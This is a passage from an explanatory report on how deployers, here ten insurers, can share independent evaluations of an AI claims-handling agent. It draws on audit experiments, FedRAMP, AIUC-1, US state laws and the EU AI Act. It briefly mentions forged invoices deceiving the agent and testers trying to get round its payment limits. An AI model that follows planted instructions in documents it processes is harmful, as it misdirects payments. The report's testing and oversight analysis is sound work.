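| 5 | 41% | Almost 100% | 29% |

Trying other evaluators can get a safe agent approved after one has wrongly refused it. But with five evaluators to try, an unsafe agent has a 41% chance of reaching all ten insurers. On average, about four insurers would deploy it, compared with one under either a single evaluator or ten separate teams. If the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes, later attempts would be less likely to succeed.

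Credit ratings are an example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Investors relied on the ratings, which did not reflect the real risk.

The insurers can prevent shopping while keeping several evaluators. They could require developers to register every assessment before it starts and disclose every result, so an insurer would see the two refusals that came before an approval. Or a neutral body could assign the evaluator. In the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, a developer could object to its assigned evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement.

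Random assignment also makes evaluators' pass rates comparable. If three evaluators each receive 40 agents at random, and one passes 32 while the others pass about 20 each, the gap is unlikely to be luck. If developers choose their own evaluators, the same gap might only mean that the makers of good agents prefer the one with the higher pass rate. The comparison needs far more agents than ten insurers will ever consider, so it would work only for a scheme that covered many industries.

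### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested central assignment and payment of auditors, run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visited each plant in the study in three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

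The system already had safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

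The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, in 2009 and 2010, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
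- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. The changes reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

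In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' reports under each system. This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives matter, and that licensing, rotation and the threat of removal may not be enough if the audited firm still chooses and pays the auditor.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a second trial that raised government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results, so extra inspections were not a clear substitute for better audits.

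Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor paid a generous flat fee could still invent the readings if there were no risk of a repeat visit. If auditors faced repeat visits but were not assigned to clients, a reputation for leniency would still win them customers.

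The results may not transfer fully to AI agents. Another team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expect a similar answer, but two honest evaluators can get quite different results for an agent if their test software differs, as the Singapore and Korean institutes did with one model. A repeat test would need the same version of the agent and the same test system before anyone could treat a difference in results as misconduct. Central assignment also would not fix a poor test run by an honest evaluator.

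### Who pays

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays the evaluator it chose | Simple, and the cost falls on the firm that profits | The evaluator wants repeat business |
| Deployers pay together | The evaluator answers to those who bear the risk | Others may use the verdict without paying |
| Compulsory levy on AI companies, held in a common fund | Companies pay but cannot choose | Needs a law and a body to run the fund |
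| Government budget | No commercial client | Taxpayers pay, and budgets can shrink |
| Trust that a company sets up | Some distance between the payer and the evaluator | The company can stop adding money |

Evidence on the first of these arrangements also comes from outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

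Kalkar and colleagues favour the compulsory levy. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it. US companies already pay a similar levy to fund the body that oversees their financial auditors, and drug makers pay fees towards government review of their products. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess. They also could not earn more for finding more failures, because that would replace a bias towards approval with one towards refusal.

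The insurers could copy much of this without a law. Each developer that wants its claims agent assessed would pay a fixed fee to the insurers' association, which would assign the evaluator. Developers have a reason to accept, since an approval could bring them ten customers. Each insurer would still have to decide separately whether to buy.

An evaluator can depend on a company for more than money. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and uses computing power for free. According to NPR, METR says it otherwise takes no payment from these companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff. A levy would not remove these ties, but a legal right to test would make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

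### What access the evaluator gets

An evaluator can test the agent as an ordinary customer. It needs nobody's permission if it buys the product, and the developer cannot prepare a special version for it. But the evaluator cannot see how the model was trained, which failures the developer already knows about, or what changed in the last update.

The evaluator needs the developer's internal documents and logs, and interviews with its staff. Developers worry about their trade secrets, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest secure environments that limit copying, with penalties for evaluators that mishandle what they see. Before testing, the evaluator would write a plan that lists the evidence it needs and explains why. The body that designates evaluators would check that the requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes.

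The deployer holds other information, such as complaints and records of human review, but may need its supplier to extract it. Kalkar and colleagues mention Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer to answer requests for data about its system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor complete data in time, which delayed later audits. The insurers could avoid this by writing the evaluator's access into their contracts with the developer.

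Evaluators get the closest access when they work inside the developer. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have access similar to that of employees, so they may see much more than an outsider would. But NPR notes that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that neither firm addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

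An evaluator needs enough time as much as it needs documents. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. It received four and reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The insurers can protect their evaluator from such deadlines by refusing to deploy an agent until the evaluation is finished.

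An evaluator also needs a third verdict besides approval and refusal. Kalkar and colleagues propose "insufficient evidence", so that a developer cannot pass by withholding unfavorable evidence. This works only if the insurers treat that verdict as a reason not to deploy.

### What the evaluator publishes

A bare list of approved agents is easy to read and protects trade secrets. But it omits the evaluation boundary and the refusals, which makes verdict shopping easier. Publishing the full report lets outsiders find mistakes, but it could also help attackers deceive the claims agent and help developers pass the next test.

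Kalkar and colleagues suggest different reports for different readers:

- The company under assessment and the body that oversees evaluators get everything.
- A developer and a deployer each get the findings that concern their own system, without the other's secrets.
- Standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous findings from many evaluations, such as common kinds of failure.
- The public gets a short statement of the overall result, the evaluation boundary and the limitations.

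The second of these reports matters most to the insurers. It would have to include failures that the developer has since fixed, because an insurer may want to test those first. All ten insurers should also be able to see refusals, even if the detailed reasons stay confidential.

### Who checks the evaluator and how to contest a verdict

Checks on an evaluator can cover its organisation or its work. A review of its staff qualifications, security and conflicts of interest is fairly cheap, but an evaluator that passes can still run a bad test. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have the oversight body also inspect individual evaluations, some chosen at random, some because the stakes were high and some after credible complaints. If a conclusion was unsound, the evaluator would pay for any further tests needed, and it could lose its status after repeated failures. That status would cover only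 certain kinds of work, so an evaluator of classroom tutors would not automatically be allowed to assess a claims agent.

Repeating only a sample of tests can deter misconduct. If each report has a 20% chance of a repeat test, as in Gujarat, the chance that at least one slanted report is retested is 67% for an evaluator that slants five reports and 89% for one that slants ten. Ordinary mistakes are harder to find with repeat tests if both tests use the same faulty answer key, so the insurers also need the planted errors and proficiency tests described earlier.

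A developer that disagrees with a refusal needs a way to contest it. In the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, the developer could fix the problem and ask for a retest, or explain why the finding is wrong. Other designated evaluators who had no part in the original test would examine technical disputes. A reserve in the common fund would pay them, and the original evaluator could not block the review. Unresolved issues would stay visible in the record.

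Appeals can let more unsafe agents through if they amount to a second try. If an independent panel retests every refused agent from the beginning, approval by either body is enough, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, and an unsafe agent's chance of approval rises from 10% to 19%. The panel could avoid much of this increase by requiring the developer to identify a specific mistake, such as claims that the evaluator marked wrongly, and reviewing only that.

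The insurers, as well as developers, should be able to appeal the evaluator's decisions. Developers have no reason to contest approvals, so their appeals alone can correct only mistaken refusals. The insurers could challenge an approval when, for instance, a local trial exposes a failure that the evaluator missed.

### US laws and the White House accord

Several US states have passed laws on outside AI assessors, and the largest AI companies have made a voluntary promise. Neither the laws nor the promise requires an insurer or a developer to have a deployed claims agent assessed.

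| Measure | What it covers | Is it mandatory? | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | AI models and systems, including those in operation | No | IVOs that the state designates |
| California AB 1405 | People and firms that carry out certain AI audits | Yes, auditors must register from 2029 | Registered auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | AI systems | No, it creates a pilot scheme | Up to five IVOs that the state approves |
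| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models, for catastrophic risks | Yes, with yearly audits from 2028 | Competent auditors who are financially independent of those developers |
| White House accord | The signatories' safety practices | No | An outside auditor or evaluator |

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill's text, as posted on GovBuddy's legislative tracking page *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs.

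SB 813 lets an IVO take payment from the party it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The Gujarat results suggest that this protection is weak. An auditor whose fee is fixed in advance can still lose next year's contract after a bad report. The law does not require random assignment, central payment or repeat tests. IVOs must report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but the reports do not have to include the results of individual assessments, so an insurer could not use them to find earlier refusals.

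An earlier draft would have made approval much more valuable to developers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but is not conclusive, which probably reduces the reward for finding a lenient assessor. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut's pilot, which became law in May 2026, offers verified companies some support of this kind in civil cases.

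California's companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors directly. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register with a channel for reporting misconduct. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. A stricter earlier draft barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months after an audit and from auditing a recent employer.

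The register may not cover the test the insurers need. SB 813 defines a "covered" audit as one that checks controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, an unregistered evaluator could test how accurately the claims agent pays claims.

Of these states, only Illinois requires companies to undergo an assessment, under a law that dates from July 2026. Its audits cover catastrophic risks from advanced models, so they will provide little evidence about mishandled claims. Kalkar and colleagues also describe two federal proposals under which licensed IVOs would assess advanced models twice a year. One, a draft from June 2026, would override some state laws on AI.

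OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, promising to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for *Fortune*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she identifies does let companies shop for a lenient assessor.

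### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 is closer to what the insurers need, because it certifies agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The requirements include protection against malicious instructions and unauthorised actions.

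Each year, an auditor collects evidence and writes a report, while AIUC runs the technical tests. AIUC repeats these tests every quarter until the next annual audit. Schellman was the first accredited auditor. BSI, an international certification company, now also audits governance, policies and operational controls under the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Desai reports that AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA have announced a joint service that combines the certificate with SOC 2, a widely used review of a supplier's general controls.

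The quarterly tests are a strength because developers update their agents often. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An insurer that looks only at the certificate could miss a failed retest.

Zeltser also criticises how much the vendor decides. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor chooses which product to certify, with which tools and in what setting. A certificate for a claims agent might therefore cover a version without the payment tool that the insurers plan to use. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. In some areas that call for judgment, such as safety and effects on society, the vendor can meet a requirement with documents alone.

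His main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The vendor can shop for an auditor but not for a tester, so the scheme combines the weaknesses of competition and monopoly. If AIUC's tests don't cover a type of failure, every certified agent may have it.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument is reasonable for harm that the insurance covers and AIUC pays for, but weaker for vendors that buy the certificate without the insurance and for harm to customers that leads to no claim. AIUC could also certify a risky agent and charge its vendor a higher premium for the risk, and deployers would see the same certificate as for a safer agent. Without published figures on how certified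 agents perform in use, it is unclear how well the certificate predicts safe behaviour.

### Several evaluators and the shortage of experts

Using several evaluators limits the damage from any one evaluator's blind spot. If the only evaluator misses that some agents accept forged invoices, every agent with this weakness may reach all ten insurers. If three evaluators share the work at random and only one has the blind spot, about two-thirds of these agents will go to an evaluator that can find the problem. Some evaluators can also specialise, and if one loses its licence, the others can take over.

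The evaluator's test system is another shared risk. If it mistakenly sent real payments, for example, it could harm every insurer connected to it. In 2026 Meta and Google each had an incident during tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. The overlap shows that competing companies can depend on one evaluator's test arrangements, though it does not by itself establish that Irregular was at fault in either case.

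The main objection to a larger group is that few people can do the work. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVO laws, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with AI companies during their careers. Strict independence rules could therefore exclude some of the best candidates.

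Evaluators also need more than technical skill. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and is one of Kalkar's co-authors, gives the example of an agent that decides whether a customer's challenge to an insurance decision is valid. No ready-made benchmark exists for this task, so the evaluator has to build a test with people who know insurance. Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, says clients can't really tell which evaluators can do the work. Both would gain from greater demand for accredited evaluators, though their account is consistent with the small size of the evaluation field.

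Adding weaker evaluators can do more harm than good. Suppose the best evaluator passes 5% of unsafe agents and two others pass 15% each. Splitting the agents equally among the three would raise the average false acceptance rate from 5% to about 12%. The insurers would have to be very worried about a shared blind spot to accept that increase. They could instead let the best evaluator lead and bring in outside specialists, which Kalkar and colleagues would allow as long as one organisation remains accountable. Part of the common fund would also pay for training and help new evaluators enter the field.

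## Relying on another organisation's assessment

An insurer that receives a shared assessment still has to work out which findings apply to its own deployment, test whatever those findings don't cover, and decide whether to go ahead. US government agencies have done this with cloud services for more than a decade, and the NHS is trying to do something similar with medical technology.

### The deployer's procedure

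Suppose one of the ten insurers, which sells home and motor policies, receives the evaluator's report on the claims agent. The evaluator found 12 errors in 1,275 claims, within its limit of 17. It tested the agent with the developer's payment tool, which can send money only to the bank account on the customer's policy. The insurer wants to give the agent a different tool that can also pay repairers, using the bank details on their invoices. About 30% of the insurer's claims end in a payment to a repairer.

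The insurer first compares the report's evaluation boundary with its own plans:

| | What the evaluator tested | What the insurer plans |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claims | Home and motor, in English | Same |
| Payments without human approval | Up to £2,000 | Same |
| Refusals | A handler approves each one | Same |
| Payment tool | Pays only the account on the policy | Also pays repairers, using details from invoices |

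A deployer relying on another organisation's assessment needs the full configuration of the assessed agent to compare it with the one it plans to deploy. A product name is not enough, because even a certificate such as AIUC-1 may cover a version with different tools.

Next, the insurer reads the exclusions and the failed tests. The assessment did not cover payments to anyone except the policyholder. The report also records that forged repair invoices deceived an earlier version of the agent in 3 of 40 attempts, after which the developer fixed the fault. The insurer should test the fix again, because a forged invoice could make its tool send money to a criminal, whereas with the developer's tool it could at worst inflate a payment to a real customer.

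The insurer then lists the gaps:

- The agent might pay the wrong repairer, or pay for work that the policy does not cover.
- A fraudster might replace the bank details on a genuine invoice.
- If the tool is slow to respond, the agent might send the same payment twice.
- Handlers have no practice in checking repairers' bank details.

Local testing starts with the check of 100 standard claims described earlier. Testers then interrupt the payment tool and submit forged invoices in a copy of the system. Finally, the insurer estimates the error rate on a random sample of claims involving repairers.

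This sample can be much smaller than the evaluator's. Twelve errors in 1,275 claims suggest a true error rate of at most about 1.5%. If that holds for the 70% of claims in which the agent pays the customer, the insurer meets its overall limit of 2% as long as

0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × e ≤ 2%

where e is the error rate on claims that involve repairers. This error rate can therefore be as high as about 3.2%. A sample of 330 such claims with no more than five errors would support that, and an agent that errs on 1% of them would pass about 88% of the time. At ten minutes a claim, handlers would need 55 hours to check the sample, compared with more than 210 for the evaluator's full test. The calculation relies on the insurer's other claims being similar to the evaluator's. If they are not, it has to test some of those too.

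No affordable number of test runs can rule out payments to strangers. If the insurer pays 20,000 repair bills a year and one in 10,000 goes to a stranger, it will pay strangers about twice a year. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test runs without such a payment.

The insurer therefore has to control this risk through permissions and human review. It can restrict the tool to repairers whose bank details staff have confirmed by phone, and stop the agent from adding or changing those details. The payment system can reject a second payment for the same invoice. The insurer can also require a handler to approve the first payment to each repairer, and plant false invoices to see whether handlers catch them. These limits change the configuration, so testers have to try to get round them and repeat any earlier tests they affect.

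A named person at the insurer, perhaps the claims director, then accepts the remaining risk in writing. That person must also have the authority to switch the agent off. The record should state the agent's version and configuration, the test results, any remaining gaps and the date the approval expires. A gap might be that nobody has tested the agent on claims where a repairer bills for one job in several parts. Without a named person, the insurer's staff may assume that the evaluator accepted the risk, while the evaluator assumes that the insurer did.

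Last, the insurer should decide before launch which changes will require a new assessment, because a team eager to install an update can easily persuade itself that the change is minor.

These steps draw on the proposals by Kalkar, Hsu and their colleagues and on government practice. They are sensible precautions, but the evidence for them is mostly expert opinion and experience.

### FedRAMP and the reuse of cloud approvals

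In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US agencies are run, told agencies to move their computing to cloud services where feasible. Each agency had to approve the security of its own systems, so agencies that bought the same service might each assess it separately. In 2011 OMB set up FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, to reduce this duplication. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, quotes the programme's approach as "do once, use many times".

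Under the original FedRAMP system, a cloud provider hired an accredited assessor to test its security. Either a sponsoring agency or a joint board of three departments then reviewed the results. Other agencies could read the same file and issue their own approvals without repeating the tests. The joint board was slow. It typically reviewed three providers a quarter and aimed to finish each review within six months, according to *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF.

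Reuse nevertheless grew quickly. The 24 large agencies that GAO tracks had 390 FedRAMP authorisations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. FedRAMP had approved 300 services by then, so each had about five authorisations on average. Some of these authorisations were a sponsor's original approval rather than reuse. Six agencies held at least 100 authorisations, while 13 held fewer than 50.

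Many agencies also used services outside FedRAMP, although OMB required them to use it. In GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of the 24 agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP. In late 2022, nine agencies reported to OMB that they were using services without FedRAMP approval. The counts come from different exercises, so the fall from 15 to nine may not be real. Officials at two agencies told GAO that some of these services met specific needs or were in use before FedRAMP existed.

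Agencies did not always trust one another's approvals either. Dave Hinchman, the GAO director responsible for the 2024 audit, told Federal News Network that this part of the programme was not working as well as people would like. He said GAO had not found the root cause, but he agreed with the interviewer that agencies readily find requirements unique to them. The ten insurers could easily find such requirements too.

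GAO could not establish whether reuse saved money. Most of the agencies' estimates for sponsoring one service fell between $69,000 and $400,000, but a few were as low as $12,000 and one was $706,000. Eight providers estimated their costs at $300,000 to $3.7 million each, or about $12.4 million in total. Agencies and providers counted different things, and some included the cost of rebuilding or approving other systems. OMB had not told agencies how to track these costs, so it could not tell whether the programme was reducing them as intended.

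Even if reuse saves money overall, each agency has a reason to wait for another to approve a service first. Four providers told GAO that they had trouble finding a sponsor, because agencies wanted to use their services but not to pay for the first approval. The insurers would face the same problem if the first to assess an agent had to pay the whole bill, but a common fund would avoid it.

FedRAMP now has a faster route called 20x, which relies more on automated checks. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, said the 20x pilot had cut approval times from months to a few weeks. GSA also gave priority to conversational AI services that federal staff would use routinely. FedRAMP approval covers the security of these services, so an agency would still have to check whether their answers are accurate.

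### What an agency must still decide

In December 2022 Congress wrote FedRAMP into law and required agencies, under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, to presume that a FedRAMP security assessment is adequate for their own approval decisions. An agency that finds the assessment file seriously deficient must record its reasons.

Despite the presumption, the agency remains responsible for complying with federal security law, and its head can require more security if there is a "demonstrable need". The provision expires on 23 December 2027 unless Congress acts.

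FedRAMP published new rules in June 2026. The terminology now separates the two decisions: FedRAMP grants a "certification", and an agency gives an "authorization" for its own system. The rules for agencies took effect on 4 July. According to FedRAMP (2026), an agency that uses a certified service must:

- complete its own authorization process;
- review the provider's guide to secure configuration and choose its settings;
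- send FedRAMP a copy of its authorization letter;
- tell FedRAMP if new information raises concerns that would probably make it withdraw the authorization.

The agency may not ask the provider for extra evidence unless its head, or someone acting for the head, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The agency may always ask the provider to clarify existing evidence.

Providers must also now produce a quarterly report on changes, known vulnerabilities and incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The report also names every agency that uses the service directly, which makes it easier to know whom to warn. The rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* says that providers that do not adapt will lose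 their certification.

The insurers could adopt a similar presumption for the review of the developer's security, so that any insurer wanting to repeat the review would have to give a reason. A presumption that the agent handles claims accurately would be much harder to justify.

### Shared AI evaluation for USAi

The US government has also begun to share methods for evaluating AI itself. In March 2026, GSA signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreement supports USAi, a platform launched in 2025 where agencies can try and compare AI tools.

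Smith (2026) writes in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that CAISI will help develop guidelines for assessment before deployment, methods for evaluating how staff use the platform, and tools for measuring performance after deployment. GSA says the two bodies will also test models in real federal workflows and write checklists that other agencies can apply to their own work. The partners hope to reduce duplication and cost, but their announcement gives no test results or estimate of savings.

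The agreement therefore seems closer to sharing methods than to issuing a verdict for every agency. An agency that processes veterans' benefits could use the same checklist as one that answers tax questions, but it would need its own test cases.

Agencies may struggle to share what they learn from buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including GSA, and found that none of the four systematically collected lessons. OMB expects agencies to contribute to a shared online repository, but officials said they were not prepared to do so because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect the lessons. Useful contract terms and testing requirements could therefore stay within one agency. All four agreed to change their policies.

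### NHS innovator passports

In England, local NHS organisations such as hospital trusts buy much of their own technology, and a supplier may have to satisfy each one separately. In July 2025 the government announced "innovator passports" to reduce this repetition. Wes Streeting, the health secretary, said in WiredGov's *'Innovator passports' set to accelerate cutting-edge NHS care* that trusts repeatedly asked suppliers for the same data in different formats. A passport would replace multiple compliance assessments, and trusts would find it on a new digital platform, MedTech Compass.

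The passports were still at an early stage of development when the government announced them. ABHI, the trade association for health technology companies, said the plan was to create a single assessment over the following two years, so the work would run until about mid-2027. In May 2026 *Innovation, economic growth, medtech and the NHS*, by the health think tank The King's Fund, reported that suppliers often still had to go "door-to-door" between NHS providers. That suggests the passports had not yet solved the problem, though the report does not show how far they had progressed.

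The main objection is that trusts may treat a listing as final and skip their own checks. In Pharmacy Business, Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the NHS Confederation, which represents NHS organisations, welcomed the passports but asked for stringent safeguards.

Evidence for the objection comes from a different NHS scheme, a register of suppliers of ambient voice technology, which are AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* states that the local organisation remains responsible for all assurance and decision-making. NHS England does not endorse the suppliers and makes only preliminary checks that their applications are complete.

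Jordan Hawkings of ORCHA says some trusts and regulatory experts nevertheless seem to think a listed product has national approval or can bypass local checks. ORCHA sells independent assessments of health technology, so it would benefit if trusts had less confidence in the register.

A statement by an organisation without that interest supports the same conclusion. In *Healthcare leaders welcome new national registry for AI note taking tools*, the NHS Confederation's policy director calls the register self-certified, but says healthcare leaders "can be sure" that the tools comply with clinical safety and data standards. A supplier's own declaration does not justify that confidence. This is one statement, though, and it does not show how many trusts have skipped their own checks.

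The passports are meant to involve a real assessment, so a trust would have better grounds for relying on one. But the trust might apply the result too widely, for example to a product connected to a patient record system that the assessor never tested. A listing could reduce this risk by stating next to the product's name who checked it, what they checked and what the trust still has to test.

### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

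The EU's AI Act assigns several duties to the provider of a high-risk AI system, which is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and write instructions that explain its purpose and limits. Before selling the system, it must also assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so deployers should not treat the result as independent.

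The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it controls the system's logs, it must keep them for at least six months. It must also report serious incidents.

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, for example a change that the provider's assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. It also takes on those duties if it gives a system a new purpose that makes the system high-risk. If the claims agent were a high-risk system, the insurer would need legal advice on whether adding its new payment tool counted as a substantial modification.

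The claims agent is probably not high-risk when it handles home and motor claims, because that use is not on the Act's list. The list does include assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, so an insurer that extended the agent to that work would face the stricter rules.

These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

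### When an approval lapses

An approval should lapse when a change could make its evidence misleading. For the claims agent, the insurers could agree on these rules:

| Event | What has to happen | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The evaluator repeats the shared tests, and each insurer repeats its 100-claim check and any affected local tests | The developer tells the evaluator and all ten insurers before the change |
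| New tool or wider permission at one insurer | That insurer tests the work it affects | The insurer tells the developer, and the evaluator if it finds a fault others may share |
| New use, such as commercial property claims | The insurer starts a new assessment for that use | The insurer tells the evaluator if it wants a shared test |
| Serious incident | The insurer suspends the affected function until it knows the cause | The insurer tells the developer and the evaluator, which warns the other nine |
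| Expiry date | The insurer reviews recent results and tests a new sample | The insurer's own risk team tells the person who accepted the risk |

The expiry date catches gradual changes that nobody reports, such as new types of fraud or handlers who have stopped reading the agent's proposals. A year is a reasonable starting point, with a shorter period for an agent that can pay large sums.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) shows how a scheme can sort changes by importance. Providers do not have to announce routine maintenance, but they must report an "adaptive" change within ten business days after completing it. For a "transformative" change, they must announce their initial plans at least 30 business days before the change and their final plans at least ten business days before, then report again after making the change and after checking it. A change that moves the service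 to a different certification class needs a new assessment.

Under the rules, for example, adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it does not expose government data to new services. Adding an AI capability is transformative if it affects government data in a new way, such as when the provider starts to train on that data.

The adaptive category may work for security, but it would be risky for the claims agent. If the developer switched the agent to a new model and reported it ten business days later, an insurer with 200 claims a day would have used the new model on about 2,000 claims. An error rate of 6% would mean about 120 mishandled claims, three times as many as the insurer's limit allows. The insurers should therefore require notice before any change of model, and the right to keep the old version until they have finished testing. They could make an exception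 for urgent security fixes, as FedRAMP does, if the developer reports the fix immediately and the tests follow.

Warnings about incidents need to go out faster. In April 2026, FedRAMP already required providers to report suspected and confirmed incidents within one hour, and it proposed varying that deadline with the certification level and the incident's likely impact, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*. A uniform one-hour deadline gets warnings out quickly, but it can produce many reports about minor problems before anyone understands them.

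A warning from one customer usually reaches others through a central body or the supplier. A US agency with serious concerns must tell FedRAMP and should tell the provider, but it does not have to contact other agencies directly. Under the EU's AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the provider and the authorities. If the provider concludes that the system breaks the Act, it must correct the problem and inform other deployers where applicable.

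The insurers should not rely on the developer alone to pass on warnings, because it may lose sales if it does. They could require each insurer to report a serious incident to both the developer and the evaluator within one working day. The evaluator would then send the other nine insurers a description that lets them test for the same fault, leaving out customers' names and details that would help a fraudster.

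Each insurer can then check whether the cause exists in its own deployment. If the first insurer's payment tool sent a payment twice because of a fault in the tool's own software, the other nine may not need to change anything. If the agent itself retries slow payments, all ten should suspend automatic payments until the developer has fixed the fault and the evaluator has retested the agent.
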